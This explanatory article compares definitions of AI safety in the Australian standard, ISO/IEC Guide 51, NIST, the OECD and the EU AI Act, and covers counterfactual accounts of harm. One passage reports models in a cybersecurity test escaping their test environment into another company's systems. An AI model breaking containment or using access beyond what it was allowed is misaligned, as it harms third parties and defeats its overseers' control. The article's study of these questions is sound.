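# Definitions of AI safety: minimising harm, protecting people and the environment, and mitigating risk

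## The three common definitions and the words they use

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, and also the condition that effort aims to achieve. The term covers problems as different as a driverless vehicle hitting a pedestrian, a recruitment program rejecting qualified applicants, and a general-purpose model helping someone build a weapon. Governments and standards bodies use it in governance frameworks, which are the laws, standards, codes and official guidance that set out how organisations should develop or use AI. Although these bodies have not agreed on one definition, most of their definitions draw on the same few ideas. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, who deserves protection and how much risk is acceptable.

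Part of the confusion arises because "AI safety" can refer to a property, a policy aim or a research field. An engineer who reports that a system is safe is describing a property of that system in a particular use. A government that adopts an AI safety policy is stating an aim, which it may pursue through inspections, staff training or complaint procedures as well as engineering. When someone is said to work "in AI safety", the term refers to a research field.

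AI safety can succeed as a research field while AI systems remain unsafe. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practice.

Technical AI safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sort its open problems into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in operation and preparing society for failures and misuse. They describe the result as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

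### Three ideas in one Australian standard

Official definitions of AI safety combine three ideas. The first is minimising harm. The British government's 2023 definition, for instance, covers understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The second is protecting people and the environment. Under the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The third is mitigating risk, which means lowering the probability or severity of harm until the remaining risk is acceptable.

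The three definitions specify different things. "Minimise harm" sets a direction but no point at which a system is safe enough, since almost any system could do a little less harm with further trade-offs. A list of people and things to protect specifies whose losses count but not how much protection they get. Only the definition based on risk includes a stopping point, an acceptable level of risk that somebody has to choose.

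Frameworks seldom use only one of these ideas. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, combines all three. It consists of ten "guardrails", or groups of recommended practices, for organisations throughout the AI supply chain. The standard creates no new legal duties. Its first version concentrates on deployers, the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, because they make up most of the Australian businesses concerned.

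In the Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, the central text of the standard, the entry for "safe and responsible AI" first requires people to design, develop, deploy and use AI "in a way that is safe", which is circular as a definition of safety. It also requires the use of AI to be human-centred, trustworthy and responsible, and AI to bring benefits while minimising the risk of negative impact on people, groups and wider society. This last clause combines the three ideas by calling on organisations to minimise risk to people.

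Elsewhere, the standard again treats the ideas separately. According to the Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard*, the standard should help business leaders to "identify, prevent, minimise and remedy" a wide range of harms, but its main purpose is to protect people's safety and rights. Guardrail 2 is about risk. An organisation records which risks it considers acceptable or unacceptable, assesses each AI system against those criteria, puts controls in place and then reassesses the risk to see whether the controls worked. The guardrail also includes a warning not to let the benefits of AI to the organisation obscure the potential harms, including harms to organisations and the environment, neither of which is in the definition.

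The standard has "safety" in its title, but the long glossary the Australian Government published with it has no entry for "safety", "AI safety" or "harm". The glossary gives three meanings for "risk": a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the chance of harm. The first two include good outcomes as well as bad ones. For example, a company that might earn more than it forecast faces a "risk" in the second sense, although this is not a safety problem.

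The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, published on 21 October 2025, updates the Australian text. It condenses the ten guardrails into six practices and addresses developers as well as deployers. The title no longer includes "safety", but the glossary now defines AI safety as principles and practices to ensure that AI is human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, so that it helps people without harming them, human rights are protected, and economic growth, sustainable development and innovation also benefit. The Centre credits this wording to the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from the international AI safety summit Britain hosted in 2023. The definition describes a policy aim. An inspector could not use it to decide whether a particular machine is safe, and promoting innovation does not in itself make a policy safer.

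### The vocabulary of Guide 51

Engineers have had a more exact vocabulary for decades. The usual reference for it is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote for people who draft safety standards. It covers products, processes, services and systems of every kind, not just AI. The 2014 text is the third edition and replaced one from 1999. ISO/IEC confirmed it as current on 14 July 2025. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines work together and share the task of reducing risk.

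An autonomous warehouse forklift can illustrate every term. The Australian Government's *Risks and harms* uses one as an example of how automation can raise risk, since the forklift acts without a person checking each movement.

In Guide 51, *harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The forklift does harm if it breaks a worker's leg, brings down a rack of goods or leaks battery acid into a drain. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the momentum of the loaded truck, a pallet four metres up or the acid in the battery. These hazards exist even when the building is empty. A *hazardous situation* arises when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, such as when a worker steps into an aisle where the forklift is travelling. Nearly always, the truck stops and nothing happens. A *hazardous event* is an event that can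 cause harm, such as the truck driving on because its scanner missed the worker. Even then, the worker may jump clear and escape harm.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC make the probability depend on exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event and on the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose that workers cross the forklift's path 50,000 times a year, that the scanner misses one crossing in a million, and that half of the workers it misses fail to get out of the way. The expected number of injuries is then

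50,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 0.025 a year,

or one every 40 years. Severity is a separate matter. At walking pace the injury may be a bruise, and at full speed it may be a death, so a forklift with the same accident rate can carry a very different risk.

Now suppose the warehouse owner builds a separate walkway that eliminates nine in ten crossings. Exposure falls to 5,000 crossings a year, and the expected rate falls to one injury every 400 years. The owner might also cap the truck's speed, which would make injuries milder and give workers more time to react. Guide 51 calls such steps risk reduction measures, and many AI frameworks call them mitigations. The risk that remains afterwards is *residual risk*. ISO/IEC assume that some will always remain, because all products and systems include hazards.

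The Guide also cautions that few or no accidents in the past do not necessarily mean a low risk, and the forklift example shows why. With one injury expected every 40 years, the original forklift has about a 95 per cent chance of causing no injuries in its first two years. A forklift ten times as dangerous would still have about a 60 per cent chance, so two years without an injury is weak evidence that a forklift is the safer one.

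People have to judge whether one injury in 400 years is good enough, because arithmetic can't settle it. *Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. They also list other factors that can help to set the level: the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands the product has to meet, its suitability for its purpose, and cost.

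The tolerable level of risk depends on context. If the same forklift is used in a hardware store that is open to the public, the people around it will include untrained customers, some of them children who may not understand the danger. A level of risk that is tolerable among trained staff may be intolerable there. The tolerable level can also change over time, because the Guide calls for reviewing it when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. If a much better scanner comes on the market at a modest price, the old forklift may no longer be safe, even though it has not changed.

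*Safety* is then "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The forklift is safe when its residual risk is no higher than the tolerable level. Reaching that level means assessing the risk, reducing it and assessing it again until it is low enough. The assessment has to cover both the *intended use*, which the supplier's instructions describe, and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the supplier did not intend but which follows from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, no manufacturer intends a worker to ride on the forks to reach a high shelf, but it is easy to predict that some workers will.

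The Australian standard defines harm more broadly than Guide 51 does. The Australian Government counts infringements of rights, lost job opportunities, discrimination against groups and damage to democratic participation. A hiring program that unfairly rejects an applicant does harm under this definition, but it may not under Guide 51, which covers only injury to people's health and damage to property or the environment.

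The definitions also differ in who sets the tolerable level of risk. Guide 51 bases it on the values of society. The Australian Government tells each organisation to set its own risk tolerance and to base its criteria on that tolerance, the likely harm to users and its own AI policy. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre keeps this approach and describes risk tolerance as the readiness to bear a risk to achieve one's objectives. That works well enough when an organisation risks only its own money. In the warehouse, however, the workers risk leg injuries for the owner's objectives, so the owner's readiness to bear the risk is poor evidence that society accepts it.

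### Why the Guide advises against the word "safe"

According to ISO/IEC, to be safe is to be protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. Many people take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding, since some level of risk is inherent in any product or system. A forklift, for example, is hazardous because of its weight, its speed and its ability to lift, all of which it needs to move pallets.

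Because readers often take "safe" as a promise that there is no risk, the Guide discourages using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add no useful information. It recommends naming the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. The Guide does not ban the words, and often uses "safety standards" in its own text. The replacement words also have the practical advantage that someone can check them. Calling a forklift safe tells a buyer little, but the buyer can measure whether it stops within two metres when a person steps in front of it.

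The advice applies readily to AI. "A safe chatbot" could mean one that refuses to explain how to make explosives, keeps users' data private, or does not encourage a distressed user to self-harm. A developer can test for each of these, and a chatbot may pass one test and fail another.

The reference to *recognised* hazards carries over less easily. Someone who knows warehouses can list most of the ways a forklift hurts people, but no such list exists for general-purpose AI systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre considers it impossible to evaluate all the ways people may use these systems, and notes that they may have capabilities unknown even to their developers. If "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, such a system can count as safe partly because nobody has yet found the hazard that matters. The formal definition is more demanding because it also covers unrecognised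 risks, which may not be tolerable. But an assessor can only compare a risk with the tolerable level after someone has identified the hazard behind it.

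## Minimising harm: what counts as harm and what minimising it requires

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance document that introduced the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government acknowledged that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and proposed to treat it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, and can affect individuals, groups, organisations, nations or the whole world. The document lists physical, psychological and economic harms, and explicitly allows for other types.

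This wording covers almost any harm from AI. If a chatbot misquotes a price and its owner loses a sale, an organisation has suffered economic harm, so the lost sale is a matter for AI safety, as a fatal crash would be. But the government planned to address only some of these harms. It focused the summit mainly on people misusing frontier models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and on people losing control of them. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and national processes.

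Three years and a change of government later, Rough (2026) still quotes the wording as the government's interpretation in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published on 12 October 2026. Rough explains it as ensuring that AI systems benefit humans and are aligned with human values, rather than causing harm. This adds benefit as a separate requirement, since a system that does nothing causes no harm but also benefits nobody.

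### The OECD and EU lists

A government that wants to count harmful events, or make companies report them, needs a more definite list of harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published one in 2024. The European Union included another in its AI Act, adopted the same year.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's terms, drawing on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. An *AI incident* is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of several kinds of harm. A *serious AI incident* involves more severe harm of the same kinds. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

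The EU's term is *serious incident*. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines it the same way as the earlier text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

| Harm to | OECD AI incident | OECD serious AI incident | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm |
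| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach | Any infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Property and the environment | Any harm | Serious harm | Serious harm |
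| Communities | Any harm | Serious harm | Not listed |

The OECD's list of serious incidents closely resembles the EU's because the OECD aligned it with the EU's draft law. The main difference is over rights. Under the EU definition, harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, but an infringement of fundamental-rights duties does not. Read literally, this definition includes a single minor infringement but excludes a minor injury. The OECD also counts harm from developing a system, such as infringing copyright by training a model on proprietary material, whereas the EU definition refers only to an "incident or malfunctioning" of a system.

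The OECD's headings cover more types of harm than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under property, and damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation under rights. They put harm to elections under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and under communities elsewhere. With these notes, the OECD list covers every type of harm that the British government named. The EU definition has no such notes, so it is unclear from its wording alone whether a large financial loss is "serious harm to property".

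What counts as harm matters to companies in practice because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems are those used where they could seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (26 September 2025) presented draft guidance that clarifies the definitions and gives examples. The Commission wanted to align its approach with the OECD's work, and at that point expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026.

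Neither body has set a threshold for "serious". Perset and Aranda leave that to each jurisdiction, and add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

### Actual and potential harm, direct and indirect causes

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to actual harm. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, the OECD calls it an *AI hazard*, a category that includes near misses.

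Guide 51 and the OECD use "hazard" differently. If the warehouse forklift fails to detect a worker, who then jumps clear, the hazard under Guide 51 is the moving forklift, while under the OECD's definition the near miss is itself an AI hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would call the near miss an incident, because their working definition covers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. They noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so two organisations could count the same year's events and publish very different totals.

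Whether to count near misses depends on what the count is for. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems that help people learn from failures from those that hold companies responsible for harm. Near misses are valuable for learning because they reveal a fault before it harms anyone. They matter less for compensation because there is no victim.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of its own models when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. Under the OECD's definitions, the escape alone would have been an AI hazard, but compromising another company's systems made it an incident. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this event was reportable under the EU Act, but that future ones may not be.

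The OECD and the EU both include harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often do harm through what people do or fail to do. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system had misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path, but the US National Transportation Safety Board named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It treated deficiencies in the system's design and risk assessment as contributing factors, so a definition limited to direct causes might have excluded this death.

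The drawback is that neither definition limits how long the chain of causes can be. If an employer replaces clerks with software and one of them later falls ill from stress, the software has arguably led to harm to health.

### What wider harms do to safety engineering

Safety engineers have to decide how many kinds of harm they can handle. *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024), an article for a professional newsletter, describes how the field's idea of harm has grown. Industries such as transport and defence traditionally concentrated on death, injury and damage to property. Over the past two decades, engineers have also begun to analyse anxiety, stress and trauma, for instance among air traffic controllers and hospital doctors, and, more recently, environmental damage. AI adds discrimination, misinformation, sudden shifts in the job market and dependence on a few powerful companies. It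 can also do harm before anyone uses it, for example through unfair working conditions for the people who label training data.

Habli and McDermid test several possible boundaries on six scenarios:

- A generative system spreads fake news that erodes confidence in independent regulators.
- A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations.
- An autonomous car misreads stop signs and crashes.
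- A system that advises doctors weakens trust in human clinical judgement.
- A health screening system performs at least as well as the existing service overall, but less well for patients with dark skin.
- AI-generated content on social media undermines confidence in an election result.

The traditional boundary, with psychological harm included, covers only the car crash. The widest boundary covers all six cases, but Habli and McDermid fear that it would overwhelm existing safety methods. They prefer a compromise in which engineers still aim to prevent physical, psychological and environmental harms, and examine other harms as possible causes of these three. Under this compromise, unequal screening counts because a missed disease is a physical harm. Weakened trust in clinical judgement counts as a direct cause of harm to patients, and fake news about regulators counts as an indirect one.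 It is less clear whether the sentencing and election cases count, because their effect on the three harms is harder to establish.

The compromise suits engineers, who already know how to trace an injury back to its causes. It serves the defendant less well, since someone who gets a longer sentence because of race has been wronged even if nobody can document a psychological injury. The OECD and EU lists both count the breach of rights itself as harm. The claim that the widest boundary would overwhelm safety methods is also a professional judgement, as Habli and McDermid did not test those methods on a real system.

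### Worse than what?

Identifying harm from an AI system requires comparing what happened with a baseline. For example, a patient may die after following an AI system's advice because the disease was already incurable. The death alone does not show that the advice harmed the patient.

The usual philosophical answer is the *counterfactual comparative account*: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. For a finite set of possible outcomes it reads

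h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have happened instead. Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the actual outcome. The symbol ā stands for a *default action*, the alternative chosen for comparison. P is the probability that the default action would have produced y\*, given everything that did happen, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The term with "max" keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the harm to expect before acting.

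Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are

- Treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- Treatment 2: 0.8

so a hospital that looked only at survival would have no reason to prefer either. According to Richens and colleagues, however, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

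The formula accounts for that preference. Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die after Treatment 1. The treatment had no effect on them, so they would have died anyway, and the expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 also leaves 200 dead, but 100 of them would have recovered without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 2 saves 400 patients who would otherwise have died, while Treatment 1 saves 300. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8.

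The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not. Its harm would be zero if it killed only people who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only people who would have recovered. Survival is 80 per cent in each case, so a trial that only counts survivors can't show which figure is right. This is a serious practical limit on any rule requiring developers to minimise harm, because measuring harm takes a model of how the system produces its effects as well as a record of results.

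Richens and colleagues account for harm in decisions by scoring each action as its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm, where λ expresses how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. They applied this to a model of the drug aripiprazole based on data from randomised trials, with a zero dose as the default. Compared with the dose that most reduced symptoms, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

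Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding uncertainty. In another example, Alice invests $80 for a return that averages $100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund the $80. An assistant that penalises variability never chooses the certain $10, and if its aversion is strong enough it cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average. It treats swings in the market as if it had caused them. By contrast, an assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

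### Objections to the counterfactual account

The choice of default action can determine whether someone is judged to have done harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a patient who dies untreated. If a doctor ignored guidelines that called for Treatment 1, the natural default is Treatment 1, and the doctor did harm. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is doing nothing, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the formula, and regard this freedom as a strength.

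Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, first object that comparing an act with not acting can miss what the act caused. They imagine a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with holding fire shows no harm, although the drone plainly killed them. Beckers and colleagues solve this by holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not actually kill anyone. The refugees would then have lived if the drone had not fired, so the bombing caused their deaths.

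Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended formula that counts only some of the paths through which an action has its effects. Beckers and colleagues reply that choosing the paths gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result.

Their second objection is to the default action, which they replace with a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the benchmark. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below this level and worse than an alternative would have brought. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

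In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern apply this approach to the two treatments. They take a cure as the benchmark, compare all the options with one another, and assume that the effects of each are independent. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 per cent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 per cent dead, but Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. Treatment 1 still does less harm, but the difference falls from ten percentage points to four.

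Richens and colleagues answer that this approach counts too much as harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and an officer does not attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper shoots the soldier because there is no rescue, and a second would have shot the soldier if there had been one. The officer could not have changed the outcome. Yet if one holds fixed that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues add that the definition is too hard to compute for complicated models. Beckers and colleagues accept that computing it is intractable in general, but expect the models needed in practice to be small.

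Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The car's driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing and concludes that the car benefited Bob. Bob says he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can justify the harm if the only alternative was worse. That justification fails if the car could have alerted Bob and he is right about his driving. The formal analysis shows that the two sides disagree about which alternatives were available, but it doesn't settle who is right.

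None of the official lists of harms specifies such a comparison. The choice matters for the screening system in Habli and McDermid's scenarios. If patients with dark skin get worse results than they did under the old service, the new system harms them compared with that service. If their results improve, but by less than everyone else's, by the same comparison they receive only an unequal benefit. Someone who thinks these patients are entitled to equally good screening would still call that inequality a harm.

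### Why nobody minimises harm literally

If a regulator takes "minimise harm" literally and compares every AI system with a world in which nobody deploys it, the safest policy is never to deploy anything. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, harm cannot be negative, and not deploying a system causes exactly zero harm because the default is compared with itself. Any system with some chance of leaving one person worse off therefore counts as more harmful than no system, however many people it would help.

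Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so it should prefer doing nothing to giving Treatment 2. For every 1,000 patients, 300 more would die under that policy than if the hospital gave Treatment 2.

The objection rules out minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues do not recommend that. Their penalised score is 0.5 for doing nothing and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is greater than 3. A doctor would therefore have to give harm more than four times the weight of benefit before leaving patients untreated.

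The advice reverses if the benchmark is a cure. Half of untreated patients die, and at least one of the two treatments would have saved 92 per cent of those. On the same independence assumption as before, treating nobody then harms 46 per cent of patients, far more than either treatment does. Minimising harm can thus mean withholding a technology or hurrying to introduce it, depending on what people are entitled to expect.

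Even with a sensible benchmark, a literal requirement to minimise harm is unworkable. Beckers and colleagues consider a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but in their example most people want the faster one even when they know the figures. If each further reduction in speed prevented a few more deaths, the same reasoning would favour driving at a crawl.

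Governance frameworks avoid these results partly by giving weight to benefits. The British government introduced its summit by listing what AI could do for drug discovery, transport and diagnosis, and presented controlling the risks as the way to obtain these benefits. The first article of the EU AI Act combines a high level of protection against harmful effects with promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation. A high level of protection demands less than the highest possible level, which would rule out most of that uptake.

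In its overview of the law, *AI Act*, the European Commission describes four levels of risk and states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. High-risk uses such as scoring exams or sorting job applications remain legal but must meet specific requirements. This approach leaves some minor harms alone and gives up any benefits the banned practices might have had.

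A limit on harm can also be a number. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a method for systems that help human experts choose the right answer. The system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. The user decides how much harm is tolerable by setting a bound between 0 and 1, and the method searches for settings that keep the average harm below it. With a bound of 0.05, for example, the system may cause fewer than five wrong answers in every hundred on average.

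An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do the same amount of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. A rule that minimises total harm would rank the two policies equally, so Beckers and colleagues add a penalty when the average harm to a particular group exceeds the average for everyone by a set amount. The penalty works only if someone has listed in advance which groups deserve this protection.

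## Protecting people, property and the environment: who and what the definitions cover

The best-known list of what AI safety should protect is in the US AI Risk Management Framework, which the OECD's policy database describes as voluntary and non-binding (*NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) sets out the framework's definition, under which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" where human life, health, property or the environment is "endangered". NIST took the wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness terms.

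### The NIST definition, phrase by phrase

*Defined conditions* are the circumstances in which the system must be safe. The definition does not specify who sets them. A forklift maker could specify a dry floor, good lighting and trained staff, and a forklift that ran over a visitor in the dark would still meet the definition. Guide 51 limits this freedom by requiring the assessor to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

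The 2018 crash in Tempe shows why the choice of defined conditions matters. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's driving system was not designed to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did. If Uber had listed "pedestrians use crosswalks" among its defined conditions, her death would not have counted as a safety failure under the definition.

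NIST asks for robustness under a different heading, "valid and reliable". Robustness includes minimising potential harm to people when a system operates in an unexpected setting. This matters most for general-purpose chatbots, because users can ask them anything and developers cannot list every condition of use in advance.

A *state* can be dangerous even if nobody gets hurt. If the forklift's scanner misses a worker who then jumps clear, the truck has still led to a state that endangered the worker's health. The near miss therefore counts as a safety failure, although the OECD would not call it an incident. The words *lead to* also cover cases where a person acts on the system's output. A system that recommends ten times the right dose endangers the patient even if a nurse gives the injection.

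This definition does not distinguish degrees of endangerment. Any moving forklift endangers the people near it a little, so on a strict reading no working forklift is safe. Guide 51 avoids this result by allowing a tolerable level of risk. The US framework reaches a similar position in another part, under which organisations should show that a system's residual risk does not exceed their risk tolerance.

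The four protected things are almost the same as those in Guide 51's definition of harm. Some losses are covered only if the terms are read broadly. Anxiety counts if "health" includes mental health, and stolen savings count if "property" includes money. Rigged elections and ruined reputations don't fit any of the four.

The definitions cover animals only indirectly, as property or as part of the environment, so an animal's own suffering does not count as harm. A milking robot that injures a cow damages the farmer's property, and a delivery drone that kills a wild bird does, at most, slight damage to the environment.

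### Why fairness and privacy are outside safety

NIST treats safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The other six are validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women can therefore be safe in NIST's sense even though it is unfair.

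The framework's discussion of trade-offs suggests a reason for this arrangement, though the framework doesn't state one explicitly. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. Suppose a hospital has only 50 records from a small ethnic group and adds random noise to all its data so that nobody can identify a patient. The noise may barely affect predictions for the majority but make those for the small group useless. Separate headings let the hospital see that it has gained privacy but lost accuracy and fairness, which a single "safety" rating would hide.

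Separate headings do not settle what the hospital should do. NIST says that analysis can reveal a trade-off, but that resolving it depends on the values at stake. It also says that organisations should resolve the trade-off openly and be able to justify the result.

The characteristics also need different tests. A broken leg is an injury in every country, but ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. NIST adds that removing harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Privacy concerns autonomy, identity and dignity, which a system can violate without putting anyone in danger. NIST has a separate privacy framework and finalised version 1.1 on 8 December 2026 (NIST, 2026).

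NIST reserves its most urgent priority for certain safety risks, so classifying discrimination as a fairness problem can lower its priority. Some faults are both fairness and safety problems. The screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin treats them unequally and endangers their health, so an assessor who records the fault only under fairness has missed a safety problem.

### What the EU AI Act protects

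The EU AI Act originally defined 68 terms, listed on the European Commission's page for Article 3, but "safety" and "harm" are not among them. Readers have to use other provisions to work out what the law protects, and those provisions do not all protect the same things.

Article 1, which states the law's purpose, calls for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". It lists the environment as an example of what the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, not as a separate item. The Charter directs EU policies towards a high level of environmental protection but does not give individuals a right to a clean environment. Article 1 does not mention property, although the Charter includes a right to it.

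The definition of a *safety component* has a shorter list. This term matters because a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, counts as high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The original definition covered a component that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was.

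Lawmakers amended the definition in July 2026, arguing in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety. The amendment keeps the alternative test, which is based on what happens if the component fails. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and was to take effect three days later.

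A forklift's emergency brake that uses AI to detect people passes both tests, since it exists to prevent injury and its failure endangers workers. A route planner that exists only to shorten journeys has no safety function, and the amended law also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation. But the planner qualifies if its failure would endanger people, for example by sending forklifts down an aisle full of pedestrians, even if the provider calls it a convenience.

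The definition refers to danger to persons or property, but the clause that overrides the convenience exclusion refers only to "health and safety". It is unclear whether a planner qualifies if the worst it could do is damage goods.

Neither version of the definition includes the environment. Suppose an AI system controls the discharge valve of a chemical plant, and its failure would kill wildlife in a remote wetland without endangering people or property. The system would not be a safety component. The EU counts serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, but the duty to report such incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems. Unless the valve controller were high-risk for another reason, that rule would not require its provider to report the dead wildlife. Ordinary pollution law would still apply to the plant.

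The Act also does not define "serious" environmental harm. A related EU law, the 2024 directive on environmental crime, gives a more detailed test for "substantial" damage. Its factors include the condition of the environment beforehand, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. Under that test, a litre of battery acid is more likely to cause substantial damage in a pond with the last population of a rare newt than in a busy harbour. The directive is only an analogy, since a test for criminal liability may not suit incident reporting.

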